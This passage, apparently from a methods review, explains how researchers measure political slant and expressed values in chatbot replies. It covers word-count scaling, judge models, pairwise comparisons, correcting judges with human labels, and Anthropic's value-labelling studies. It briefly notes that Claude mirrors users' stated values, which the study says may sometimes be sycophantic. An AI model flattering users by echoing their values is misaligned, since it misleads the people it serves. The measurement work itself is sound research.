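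Hedging causes more trouble when one side's reference text uses the hedging words more often. Laver and colleagues keep even the most common words in the analysis and assume that differences in how often the reference texts use them carry information. Suppose the left text uses "may" three times in 100 words and the right text once, perhaps only because a more cautious person drafted the left text. "May" then scores −0.5. An AI-written text that uses "workers" and "taxpayers" five times each and "may" twice scores exactly 0. If the next version of the model uses "may" six times and four fewer neutral words, with everything else the same, Wordscores moves the estimate to −0.50 and class affinity scaling moves it to −0.40, even though the political content has not changed.

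Removing common words before counting, as Rozado does and as Perry and Benoit do, removes "may". It does not remove hedges made of ordinary vocabulary, such as "it is important to consider", which a researcher would have to list for each model. Wordfish's word effects absorb any style that all the texts share, so a shared style does no harm, but Wordfish does pick up differences in style between models.

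Copying is the worst of the three problems because it reverses the sign under every method in the table. A phrase list makes the effect stronger because it counts only politically charged terms, which users with firm opinions are likely to use. It also counts a phrase the same way whether the reply adopts it or disputes it. For example, a reply that explains why the term "death tax" is misleading adds at least one use of a Republican phrase to the count, and a long explanation adds several.

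The obvious way to correct for a model echoing its users is to ignore any phrase in a reply that already appears in the user's message. But this also discards phrases the model would have chosen anyway, and it leaves even less text to count. It can't remove subtler influence, as when a user writes "illegal immigrants" and the model answers with "border security". Researchers can at least report the estimate both with and without the shared phrases. If the two differ a lot, much of the apparent position came from the users.

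## Positions from language models that read the text

A language model processes whole sentences, so it can usually distinguish a reply that adopts a term such as "death tax" from one that disputes it, which a phrase count cannot do. Many researchers now use a judge model, which is a language model or trained classifier that labels or scores texts. Its output can be turned into a position in several ways, each of which can introduce different errors.

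### Asking for a score and averaging

The simplest procedure is to ask for a number. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave chat models single tweets by members of the US Congress and asked, "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" The model had to answer with a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or with "NA" if the tweet had no political content. They split longer texts, such as British party manifestos, into sentences and scored each one. The position of author $i$ is the average

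$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k} s_{ik}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the score of passage $k$ and $n_i$ is the number of passages that received a number. For a chatbot, the passages would be its replies or the sentences in them. The method is cheap: GPT-4 scored 900 tweets for $1.50, while human raters cost £1,626.

Le Mens and Gallego found that GPT-4o's scores for individual tweets had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings of about 20 people per tweet. The correlation was 0.68 among Democrats' tweets alone and 0.66 among Republicans', so a good part of the overall figure comes from telling the two parties apart. Because chatbots probably differ from one another much less than Democrats differ from Republicans, the within-party correlations are the better guide to how well this method would separate chatbots.

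The average also depends on which passages the model scores. Of the 899 tweets in the comparison, GPT-4 Turbo gave scores to 469, GPT-4o to 557 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B to 891. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, of which 20 are political and 80 are purely factual, and two judges both score each political reply 30. The judge that marks the factual replies "NA" gets an average of 30, while the one that scores them as a neutral 50 gets 46.

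*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports that some models assigned a political position to passages with no political content, such as "I agree". To avoid such scores, O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, first asked the model whether a tweet was ideological and requested a score only if it was. This made the scores of senators' tweets much more consistent with the positions the model gave the senators themselves. Anyone comparing chatbots should decide how to identify political replies before scoring, and apply the same filter to every chatbot.

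Language models also return a few scores far more often than others, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. A partial remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it puts 60% on 6 and 40% on 7, the score is 6.4 instead of 6. This doesn't help when the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama 3.3 70B did. The companies behind closed models also give little or no access to the probabilities.

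### Comparing texts in pairs

A researcher can show the judge two texts and ask which is more conservative, instead of asking for a number. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used pairwise comparisons to place US federal agencies, partly because comparisons do not depend on the scale a model uses for its scores. The models in that study compared agencies by name, but the same procedure works with texts.

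The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the system that rates chess players, turns the choices into positions. It assumes that the judge picks text $i$ over text $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the positions. The difference $z_i - z_j$ is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks $i$.

Suppose chatbots A, B and C answer the same 20 questions about housing, and for each question the judge picks the more conservative reply from each pair. It picks A over B 15 times, B over C 15 times and A over C 18 times. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, with natural logarithms of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. Positions of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C fit these results exactly, because the differences between them equal those logarithms.

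Adding 5 to all three positions would fit just as well, so B's zero does not mean that B is centrist. All three chatbots could be well to the left. The gap between two chatbots measures how reliably the judge can tell them apart, not how far apart their politics are. If the judge had picked A in all 20 comparisons with B and all 20 with C, a larger gap would always fit better, so A would have no finite best-fitting position. This could happen even if A's replies were only slightly more conservative, as long as they were consistently so. Perry and Benoit's classifier was overconfident for much the same reason.

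Models may also favour whichever text comes first, so Licht and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for a thousand replies, although comparing a sample is usually enough.

Human raters tend to be more reliable when they compare texts than when they score them directly. Licht and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models, using survey answers that expressed fear of immigration, campaign advertisements, and statements in congressional hearings. Comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores, but probability-weighted scores did as well or better at lower cost. None of these tasks placed texts from left to right, so the result may not fully apply to political positions.

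### Testing a sentence against a hypothesis

An entailment classifier has a narrower task. It takes a passage and a hypothesis written by the researcher, and outputs whether the passage supports the hypothesis. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) gives the example of the headline "I'm Joining the Republican Party. Here's Why." and the hypothesis "The author of this text supports Republicans." The correct output is yes if a person who read the headline would conclude that the hypothesis is true.

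These classifiers are usually much smaller than chat models, and many are free to download, so a researcher can keep a copy and rerun the same measurement years later. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) includes two of them, one of which, Political DEBATE, was trained specifically for political texts. To place a chatbot, a researcher could test every sentence it writes against "the author supports conservatives" and "the author supports liberals", then subtract the share of sentences that match one statement from the share that match the other.

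Many replies would support neither hypothesis. Burnham notes that a political text, such as a headline that states facts, need not express a preference. Most of the political messages in Zu's count asked for information, and a good answer may take no side. The classifier would miss any slant in such an answer's choice of facts.

### Semantic Scaling: from stances to positions

Burnham's Semantic Scaling combines many such labels. The researcher chooses topics, writes liberal and conservative hypotheses for each, and counts how often each author's texts support each hypothesis. Every topic contributes two counts, because someone can describe themselves as "pro-life" and also oppose a six-week abortion ban. The model for the counts is

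$$x_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(y_i,\,p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \delta_j + \alpha_j\theta_i$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of author $i$'s texts that take stance $j$, and $y_i$ is the total number of texts by that author. As in the model for roll-call votes, $\theta_i$ is the author's position, $\delta_j$ is how common the stance is in general, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply it separates the two ends of the scale. Dividing by the total keeps a moderate who posts constantly from looking more conservative than a conservative who seldom posts.

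Burnham tested Semantic Scaling on 10,000 politically active Twitter users and compared it with Tweetscores, which estimates users' positions from their connections on the network. For the 100 users on whom the two methods disagreed most, a research assistant read and labeled samples of their tweets. The labels correlated at 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and at 0.18 with Tweetscores. This is good evidence that Semantic Scaling captures the positions people express in their tweets, although one reader's labels are a weak standard for comparison.

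The total $y_i$ causes a problem with chatbots because their users choose the topics. Burnham's main version treats the choice of topic as politically informative, which makes sense for people who decide what to tweet about. Suppose two chatbots take the liberal side in 40% of their replies about guns and never take the conservative side. One gets 100 questions about guns among 1,000 conversations, and the other gets 300. Their liberal replies about guns then make up 4% and 12% of all their replies, so the main version would tend to place the second chatbot further left. Burnham also describes a version that divides by the number of texts on each topic. It would treat the two alike, so it suits chatbots better.

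The choice of hypotheses also determines what the scale measures. When Burnham combined policy questions with attitudes to parties and their leaders, the scale placed the progressive House Democrats known as the Squad further to the right than most people would expect, because they criticise Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues do. A chatbot that readily criticises Democratic politicians could look conservative for the same reason, regardless of what it writes about policies such as healthcare.

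In Parschan's comparison of 17 scaling methods, changing the settings shifted the estimates from Semantic Scaling more than those from ask-and-average scoring. After allowing for party, corpus and other circumstances, setting changes that moved all parties in the same direction accounted for 28% of the remaining variation under Semantic Scaling and 9% under ask-and-average. The choice of entailment model and the wording of the hypotheses mattered most. For one pairwise method the share was 81%, but this rests on only four combinations of settings and falls to 36% after correcting for runs that reversed left and right.

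### What the judge adds to the scale

All these methods can recognise a position when its wording changes, and they can account for negation. "Let landlords set their own prices" and "abolish rent control" have no words in common, but a language model can place both on the same side. The researcher can also choose the dimension in advance. Le Mens and Gallego scored the manifestos separately on economic and social policy, while Wordfish derives its dimension from the data. Methods based on word counts can also confuse a regional habit with a political view. Burnham's example is "y'all", which such a method might associate with hostility to Joe Biden because it is more common in the American South.

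A judge model's scores are less transparent than word counts, since nobody can break a score of 35 down into the contributions of particular words. The researcher supplies the word "left", and the model's own associations determine what counts as left. Instructions can narrow what the model takes a term to mean. When O'Hagan and Schein asked for the positions of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders on an authoritarian–libertarian scale, the answers varied much less once the prompt explained informally what the scale meant.

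The centre of the scale also depends on the judge. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports a check of three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using three responses written as controls. Positive scores mean left-leaning. On average, the left-leaning response scored 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is about 35 points from the left-leaning control and 78 from the right-leaning one. The balanced response may itself have leaned slightly left, and one text isn't enough to show whether the judges' centre is off. But a chatbot that always wrote like that response would get a left-leaning average, and readers couldn't tell from the average alone that a text meant to be balanced gets the same score.

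### Four judges and two encyclopedias

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) show in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* how much the choice of judge can matter. They collected the Grokipedia and English Wikipedia articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who were members of a government between 2016 and 2023. Four judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each rated every article once, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (fully neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

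DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. All four judges nevertheless rated Grokipedia's articles neutral less often than Wikipedia's:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

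All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the judges seldom contradicted one another about whether an article favoured or disfavoured its subject. They differed mainly in how much slant an article could have and still be rated neutral.

Each percentage in the table therefore reflects the judge as well as the encyclopedia. The ranking varies much less between judges, provided the same judge rates both encyclopedias. If DeepSeek had rated Grokipedia and Claude had rated Wikipedia, Grokipedia would have looked far more neutral, at 84% against 35%. The size of the gap also depends on the judge, and is more than four times as large in Claude's ratings as in Grok's.

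Vlahos and colleagues also measured political slant without asking a judge what is left or right. They took expert ratings of each politician's party on economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and other matters from the V-Party dataset, and used regression to estimate how the favourability of an article changed with those ratings. Grokipedia's articles were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation that a politician's party stood further to the economic right. For Wikipedia the change was almost exactly zero. A party's support for LGBT equality was associated with more favourable articles on Wikipedia (0.08 points) and less favourable ones on Grokipedia (−0.10 points).

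This design corrects for more judge bias than a panel alone could. The separate regressions for each encyclopedia account for a judge that scores every politician too favorably. Another regression compares the two articles on the same politician, so if a judge adds the same amount to the score of any article about a right-wing politician, that amount cancels out.

The judges' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be. Language models are generally trained on Wikipedia, among much else, so all four may have learned to treat its tone as the standard for a neutral encyclopedia. The prompt's definition of neutrality also drew on Wikipedia's own policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed that definition for a sample of 100 article pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition was not the main cause of the ratings, though the training could still be. The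 researchers have not yet compared the ratings with human ones.

### Why rankings hold up better than levels

Licht and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B ranked campaign advertisements by negativity about equally well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 with the human ranking. But Llama's typical error in the scores themselves was more than twice Qwen's (0.29 against 0.13), a difference the correlations don't show.

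In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much emphasis parties in Japan and South Korea put on various issues, without giving the models any text to read. They took the correct answers from human coding of the parties' manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best single fixed answer. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, while always giving the lowest level would have scored 37.9%. The models mostly overstated the emphasis, but did so fairly consistently, so they largely preserved the order of the parties. Placement accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt contained the correct levels, which shows that the models could use the scale. A judge that reads a text but relies on what it already associates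 with the party may make the same sort of error.

Verdicts on single replies are still not dependable. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three judges on about 23,000 open-ended responses from ten models. Each pair of judges agreed on whether a response was against, neutral or in favour in only 61% to 72% of cases. Agreement was much higher in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), with alphas of 0.91 and 0.82 for two sets of prompts. Its judges were given the two opposing positions on each topic, which may have helped, but the two studies also used different responses and judges. Averaging over many replies removes much of the random disagreement, but it doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction.

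### Judges that rate their own family's text

Companies often use their own models to evaluate their other models, so it matters whether a judge favours related models. In the Vlahos study, even Grok rated the encyclopedia that Grok had written as less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the slant is in the articles, not the judges. The result is evidence against simple favouritism, but all four judges may share a preference for Wikipedia's style. Grok also found the smallest gap of the four between the two encyclopedias, which could reflect mild favouritism or a general tendency to rate texts more alike.

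*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) separates judges' favouritism towards their own model family from real differences in text quality, though it tested judgements of writing rather than politics. Three judges scored 90 texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on a scale from 0 to 10. Popov predicted the score each judge would give its own family's texts without favouritism, using the judge's general strictness and the other judges' scores for each family. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family 0.28 lower. Applying the same correction for self-preference to every judge would therefore make some judges' scores worse.

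Even the filename changed the scores. Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from its own family 0.16 points higher when the filename attributed them to Gemini than when it attributed them to a rival. These label effects varied from text to text, so subtracting a constant would not remove them. Chatbot replies sometimes mention the model or its maker, so researchers should delete such mentions before a judge model scores the text.

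It is an open question whether judges also rate the politics of related models as closer to the centre. This seems plausible, since models with similar training may apply a similar standard of balance. The usual precaution is to choose judges from companies whose models are not under test, as *Templated or fully synthetic?* did with judges from China, the European Union and the United States. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge other companies' models and repeated the scoring with GLM-4.7, which is from a different family. The two judges ranked the models consistently. Choosing judges this way protects against favouritism towards related models, but not against associations that most models share.

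### Describing a position and taking it

If a user asks a chatbot to set out the case against abortion, the reply will be full of conservative arguments, and a language model asked to judge the text's position could reasonably score it as highly conservative. That score describes the text correctly but is misleading as evidence of the chatbot's own slant, because the same chatbot might argue for abortion rights equally well if asked. A better judge would not remove this error, which comes from the user's influence on the text.

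A judge asked "Where does this text stand?" may score the text's content, whereas one asked whether "the author of this text supports restricting abortion" has to assess what the author endorses. But even the second wording fails for a letter that the chatbot drafted for a user, because the apparent author is the user. The judge needs to see the user's request to tell whether the user asked for the argument or the chatbot volunteered it.

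To separate description from endorsement, researchers can ask the judge model for two labels, one for the positions a reply describes and another for any position it endorses beyond what the user requested. They can test the judge with texts written for the purpose: a fair summary of conservative arguments, the same summary with an endorsement at the end, and liberal versions of both. If the two summaries without endorsements get very different endorsement scores, the judge is confusing description with support. In pairwise comparisons, both replies should answer the same request. Otherwise, the judge may pick a reply as the more conservative one only because its user asked for a conservative text.

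### Correcting the judge with human labels

Most studies check their judges against human ratings, but such a check does not correct the judges' errors. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a fairly typical check. Three volunteers rated 100 responses from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and their average ratings correlated at 0.63 with the average of three judges. This was a demanding test because the responses came from the condition in which the judges agreed least. However, as with Rozado's phrase measure, even a perfect correlation would not show that the judges had placed the centre correctly.

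Human labels can correct an average if people label a random sample of the same corpus. Let $f_i$ be the judge's score for reply $i$ and $h_i$ the human score. With $N$ replies in the corpus and $n$ in the labelled sample, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (h_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average and the second is an estimate of the judge's error. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 replies from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and the average is −0.30. People then score 200 randomly chosen replies, and their scores are on average 0.18 further to the right than the judge's scores for the same replies. The corrected average is −0.12. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about $0.5/\sqrt{200} = 0.035$, so the chatbot still appears to lean left, but by less than half as much. Prediction-powered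 inference and design-based supervised learning are more general methods based on the same idea.

The correction works even with a poor judge, but the judge's scores then add little precision. If judge and human scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.63, the standard error is only about 14% smaller than with the 200 human labels alone. At a correlation of 0.90, it is about 55% smaller. The relevant correlation is the one within the corpus under study, which for a single chatbot's replies may be well below the figure for a mixture of Democrats and Republicans.

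Researchers can also use human labels to train a judge. Licht and colleagues found that a small model trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons could match or beat much larger models that had only been given instructions. The small model also stays the same, whereas a company may update or withdraw a chat model mid-study.

Both uses of human labels make the scale depend on the people who supplied them. If the labellers lean left, their idea of the centre probably will too, so a study should recruit people with a range of political views and report how much they disagree. Each chatbot also needs its own random sample of labelled replies, because a correction estimated on one chatbot's text can be wrong for another's, especially if the judge is related to one of them.

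## Value labels and value axes from conversation logs

When researchers ask a judge model to place a text on a scale from left to right, they have chosen the scale in advance. Expressed values have no ready-made scale, and it isn't obvious which few dimensions would best separate one reply from another. Anthropic's researchers therefore first had Claude label the values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, then derived scales from the labels that tend to occur together. They did this in two studies fifteen months apart, and the second fixes several problems with the first.

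### Labelling the conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them. The researchers used the privacy-preserving approach described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues), so they saw only aggregated results. The system also drops any feature that occurs in only one or a few conversations.

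Many conversations leave little room for values, so Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, first graded each one from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective). A question about the capital of France is level 1, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" is level 4. Huang and colleagues kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with 97.8% of the decisions to keep or drop them.

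This filter is sensible for a study of values, but it would remove a lot of political text. The instructions to Haiku give "Explain why Paris became France's capital" as an example of level 2, so the filter would probably also remove a request to explain why rents have risen. Most of the political messages Zu counted were requests of this kind, so the study would miss much of any slant in the choice of facts.

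Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and labeled the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each. It included values that the response only implied. For example, if a user complains about a role at work that doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". For users, the model recorded only values they stated explicitly.

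Huang and colleagues also tried the prompts on a few conversations from WildChat. In one, a user wanted proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot described both scholarly views and recommended consulting a scholar, and the labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, a user wanted shorter titles for listings of artificial food. The filter kept this conversation as subjective, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Many value labels describe competent work and have little to do with moral outlook.

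The full sample produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. But three quarters of the labels each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125.

A program grouped labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then grouped those into 26 and finally into 5, and the researchers edited the names and descriptions. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge and reasoning) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%. The hierarchy doesn't show which values appear in the same conversations, so it can't yet be used to place a model on a scale.

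### What the 98.8% agreement means

Six people checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Their judgement matched the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases (79 of 80) and the labels for users' values in 93.8%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The reviewers thought of the values they would have named, and checked whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. They did not label the conversations independently and then compare the results. The check shows that the labels are seldom unreasonable, but two quite different lists could both pass it, so another labeller might have chosen different values. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

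The reviewers also had trouble distinguishing between describing a position and taking it. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it is doubtful whether anyone should attribute that value to Claude. Huang and colleagues kept such labels because their definition of a value covers anything that guides the content of a reply. They found the distinction hardest to draw for real-world material such as marketing copy, and easier for fiction.

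### Values depend on the task

To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times each combination occurred with the number expected if values and tasks were unrelated. For each pairing of a value with a task, they calculated

$$r = \frac{n - e}{\sqrt{e\,(1-a)(1-b)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations that combine the value and the task, $e$ is the number expected if the two were unrelated, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of all conversations with the value and with the task, respectively. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations ask for relationship advice and 100 have the label "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about 5 conversations would combine them. If 40 do, $r$ is about 16, well above the study's significance threshold of 4.33. The threshold is high because the study tests thousands of values at once.

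"Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, as was "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. However, $r$ grows with the number of conversations. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, $r$ in the example would be 51 instead of 16. Huang and colleagues compare values of $r$ to judge which of two associations is stronger, but a larger $r$ may only mean that the value or task is more common.

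The values also depend on the user. When a user expressed a value and Claude supported it, the labels for Claude's values included the same one about 20% of the time. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the study, acknowledges that this mirroring is sometimes appropriate and sometimes sycophantic, and that the results do not show which.

### The 3% of conversations with strong resistance

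Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how the assistant responded to the user's values. It labeled the response as strong support in 28.2% of conversations, reframing in 6.6% and strong resistance in 3.0%. Users who met strong resistance disproportionately expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", often while asking for content likely to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

The instructions count any refusal as strong resistance, so the 3.0% is partly a refusal rate and depends on how many people ask for things that Claude refuses to do. This reading is more mundane than Anthropic's suggestion that conversations with strong resistance might reveal Claude's "deepest, most immovable values".

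The study's comparison of models shows how much this can matter. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted the user in 9.5% of subjective conversations, over three times the rate for the Sonnet models. Huang and colleagues then compared the models on two common kinds of task:

| Strong resistance in | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
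| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted less often than the other models in both kinds of task, so its higher overall rate of resistance must come from other tasks or from a different mix of tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" even after allowing for the task. Its higher rate of strong support in creative writing (58.7%, against 40.2% and 37.2%) fits that conclusion, but its resistance rates in these two kinds of task do not. The comparison is also rough, because the program grouped each model's tasks separately and the researchers matched the groups by their descriptions.

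A fair comparison of models must account for the task, the topic and the user's values together. This was difficult partly because the privacy system returned totals for groups of conversations, so Huang and colleagues could normally relate only two features at a time, such as value and task.

### A fixed list of 339 values

The second study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, appeared in July 2026. The researchers grouped the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. They sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, drawing equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* that the conversations came from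 two weeks in May 2026 and that Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling.

The labeller now marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, making about 105 million decisions in total. This improved on the free labelling in the first study, where "clarity" and "clear communication" were separate labels, and a missing label could mean either that the value was absent or that the model had picked a different word. A fixed list gives every conversation a row of ones and zeros that a researcher can compare with any other.

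Before comparing the models, Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. A standard way to do this is to predict each label from those features and subtract the prediction from the label. Suppose Claude expresses encouragement in 60% of conversations about job applications and in 20% of those about contracts. An encouraging reply then counts as +0.8 in a conversation about a contract and +0.4 in one about a job application. The adjustment can remove only the differences between users that the recorded features capture.

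### From 339 labels to four axes

The next step was dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few that preserve as much of the variation as possible. The most common technique for this is principal component analysis. A toy example with eight conversations and five labels, leaving out the controls, shows how it works.

| Conversation | Warmth | Encouragement | Rigor | Accuracy | Brevity | Position |
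|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warmth occurs with encouragement in three of its four conversations but with accuracy in only one. The method looks for a weight $v_k$ for each label $k$ and gives conversation $i$ the position

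$$z_i = \sum_k v_k(x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k), \qquad \sum_k v_k^2 = 1$$

where $x_{ik}$ is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the label's average. Among all possible sets of weights, it picks the one that spreads the conversations out the most. Here the best weights are ½ for warmth and encouragement, −½ for rigor and accuracy, and 0 for brevity, which is unrelated to the other four. These weights produce the positions in the last column. Nobody told the method that warmth and rigor belong at opposite ends. That came from the pattern of ones and zeros, although a person still has to look at the weights and give the axis a name.

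Each label has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 1.25 across the five. The positions have a variance of 0.5, so the axis captures 40% of the total variance. The method finds a second axis by repeating the search among positions that are uncorrelated with those on the first axis.

If one model had written replies 1 to 4 and another had written replies 5 to 8, their average positions would be +0.5 and −0.5. The replies' positions have a standard deviation of 0.71, so each model would be 0.71 standard deviations from the overall mean. Anthropic also reports its models' positions in standard deviations.

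Conversations 3, 4, 7 and 8 all score zero, even though conversation 7 has all four of the values on the axis and conversation 8 has none. A score near the middle can therefore mean that a reply is both warm and rigorous or that it is neither. Similarly, a moderate average on political questions can result from strong opposing opinions that cancel out.

Anthropic kept four axes. The table lists some of the labels that contribute most to each end.

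| Axis | Labels at the first end | Labels at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | compliance, respect for preferences, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization |

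The axes have distinct names but share some labels. "Accommodation" and "respect for preferences" help define both deference and brevity, and "transparency" counts towards both rigor and candor. A model that accommodates users more will tend to move towards both deference and brevity, so a reader shouldn't treat the two movements as separate findings.

### Where the three models stand

Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations and expressed the results in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

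| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigor | about 0.07 rigor |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution. The labeller also wrote short descriptions of how Claude expressed each value. In these descriptions, Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks that the user hadn't asked about and pushed back on false assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 more often used humour, comforted users without judgement and affirmed their ideas.

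The 0.07 for Opus 4.7 follows from the other two figures in its row, because the positions of three equally large samples must add up to zero. Anthropic states that Opus 4.7 leans the most towards rigor, but by these figures Opus 4.6 does. The gap is too small to support a firm claim about which of the two Opus models is more rigorous.

As with Wordfish, the positions are relative to this set of texts, and adding a fourth model would shift them even without refitting the axes. The average gives each of the 20 languages a weight of 5%, whatever its share of actual use, so it doesn't describe the typical Claude conversation.

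### What 15% of the variation means

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in the labels. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and user values. The other 85% includes patterns among smaller groups of values and errors by the labeller. Two conversations can have identical positions on all four axes and still differ in most of their labels.

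Still, 15% is far more than chance would produce. If all 339 labels varied independently and by the same amount, any four axes would capture about 4/339, or 1.2%, of the variation. The axes therefore reflect a real tendency for certain labels to occur together. They summarize the most common patterns reasonably well, but they describe any single reply poorly.

The 15% figure also does not measure the differences between models, which are much smaller. Based on the positions in the table, model identity accounts for only about 3% of the variance along the Deference vs. Caution axis. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.33 standard deviations apart on that axis. If conversations follow a bell curve around each model's average, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models. Most users would struggle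 to notice this difference from a handful of conversations.

Such a small difference is still easy to detect in a large sample. The standard error of an average over $n$ independent conversations is $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. Each model has about 103,000 conversations, so the standard error is about 0.003, and an average of 0.24 is about eighty times larger. With 100 conversations per model, the standard error of the gap between two models would be 0.14, and a gap of 0.33 would be only just detectable. The real errors are somewhat larger than this formula gives because some conversations come from the same users.

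As with any judge model, a larger sample does not reduce the labeller's systematic errors. Label quality therefore matters much more than the number of conversations when measuring differences of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

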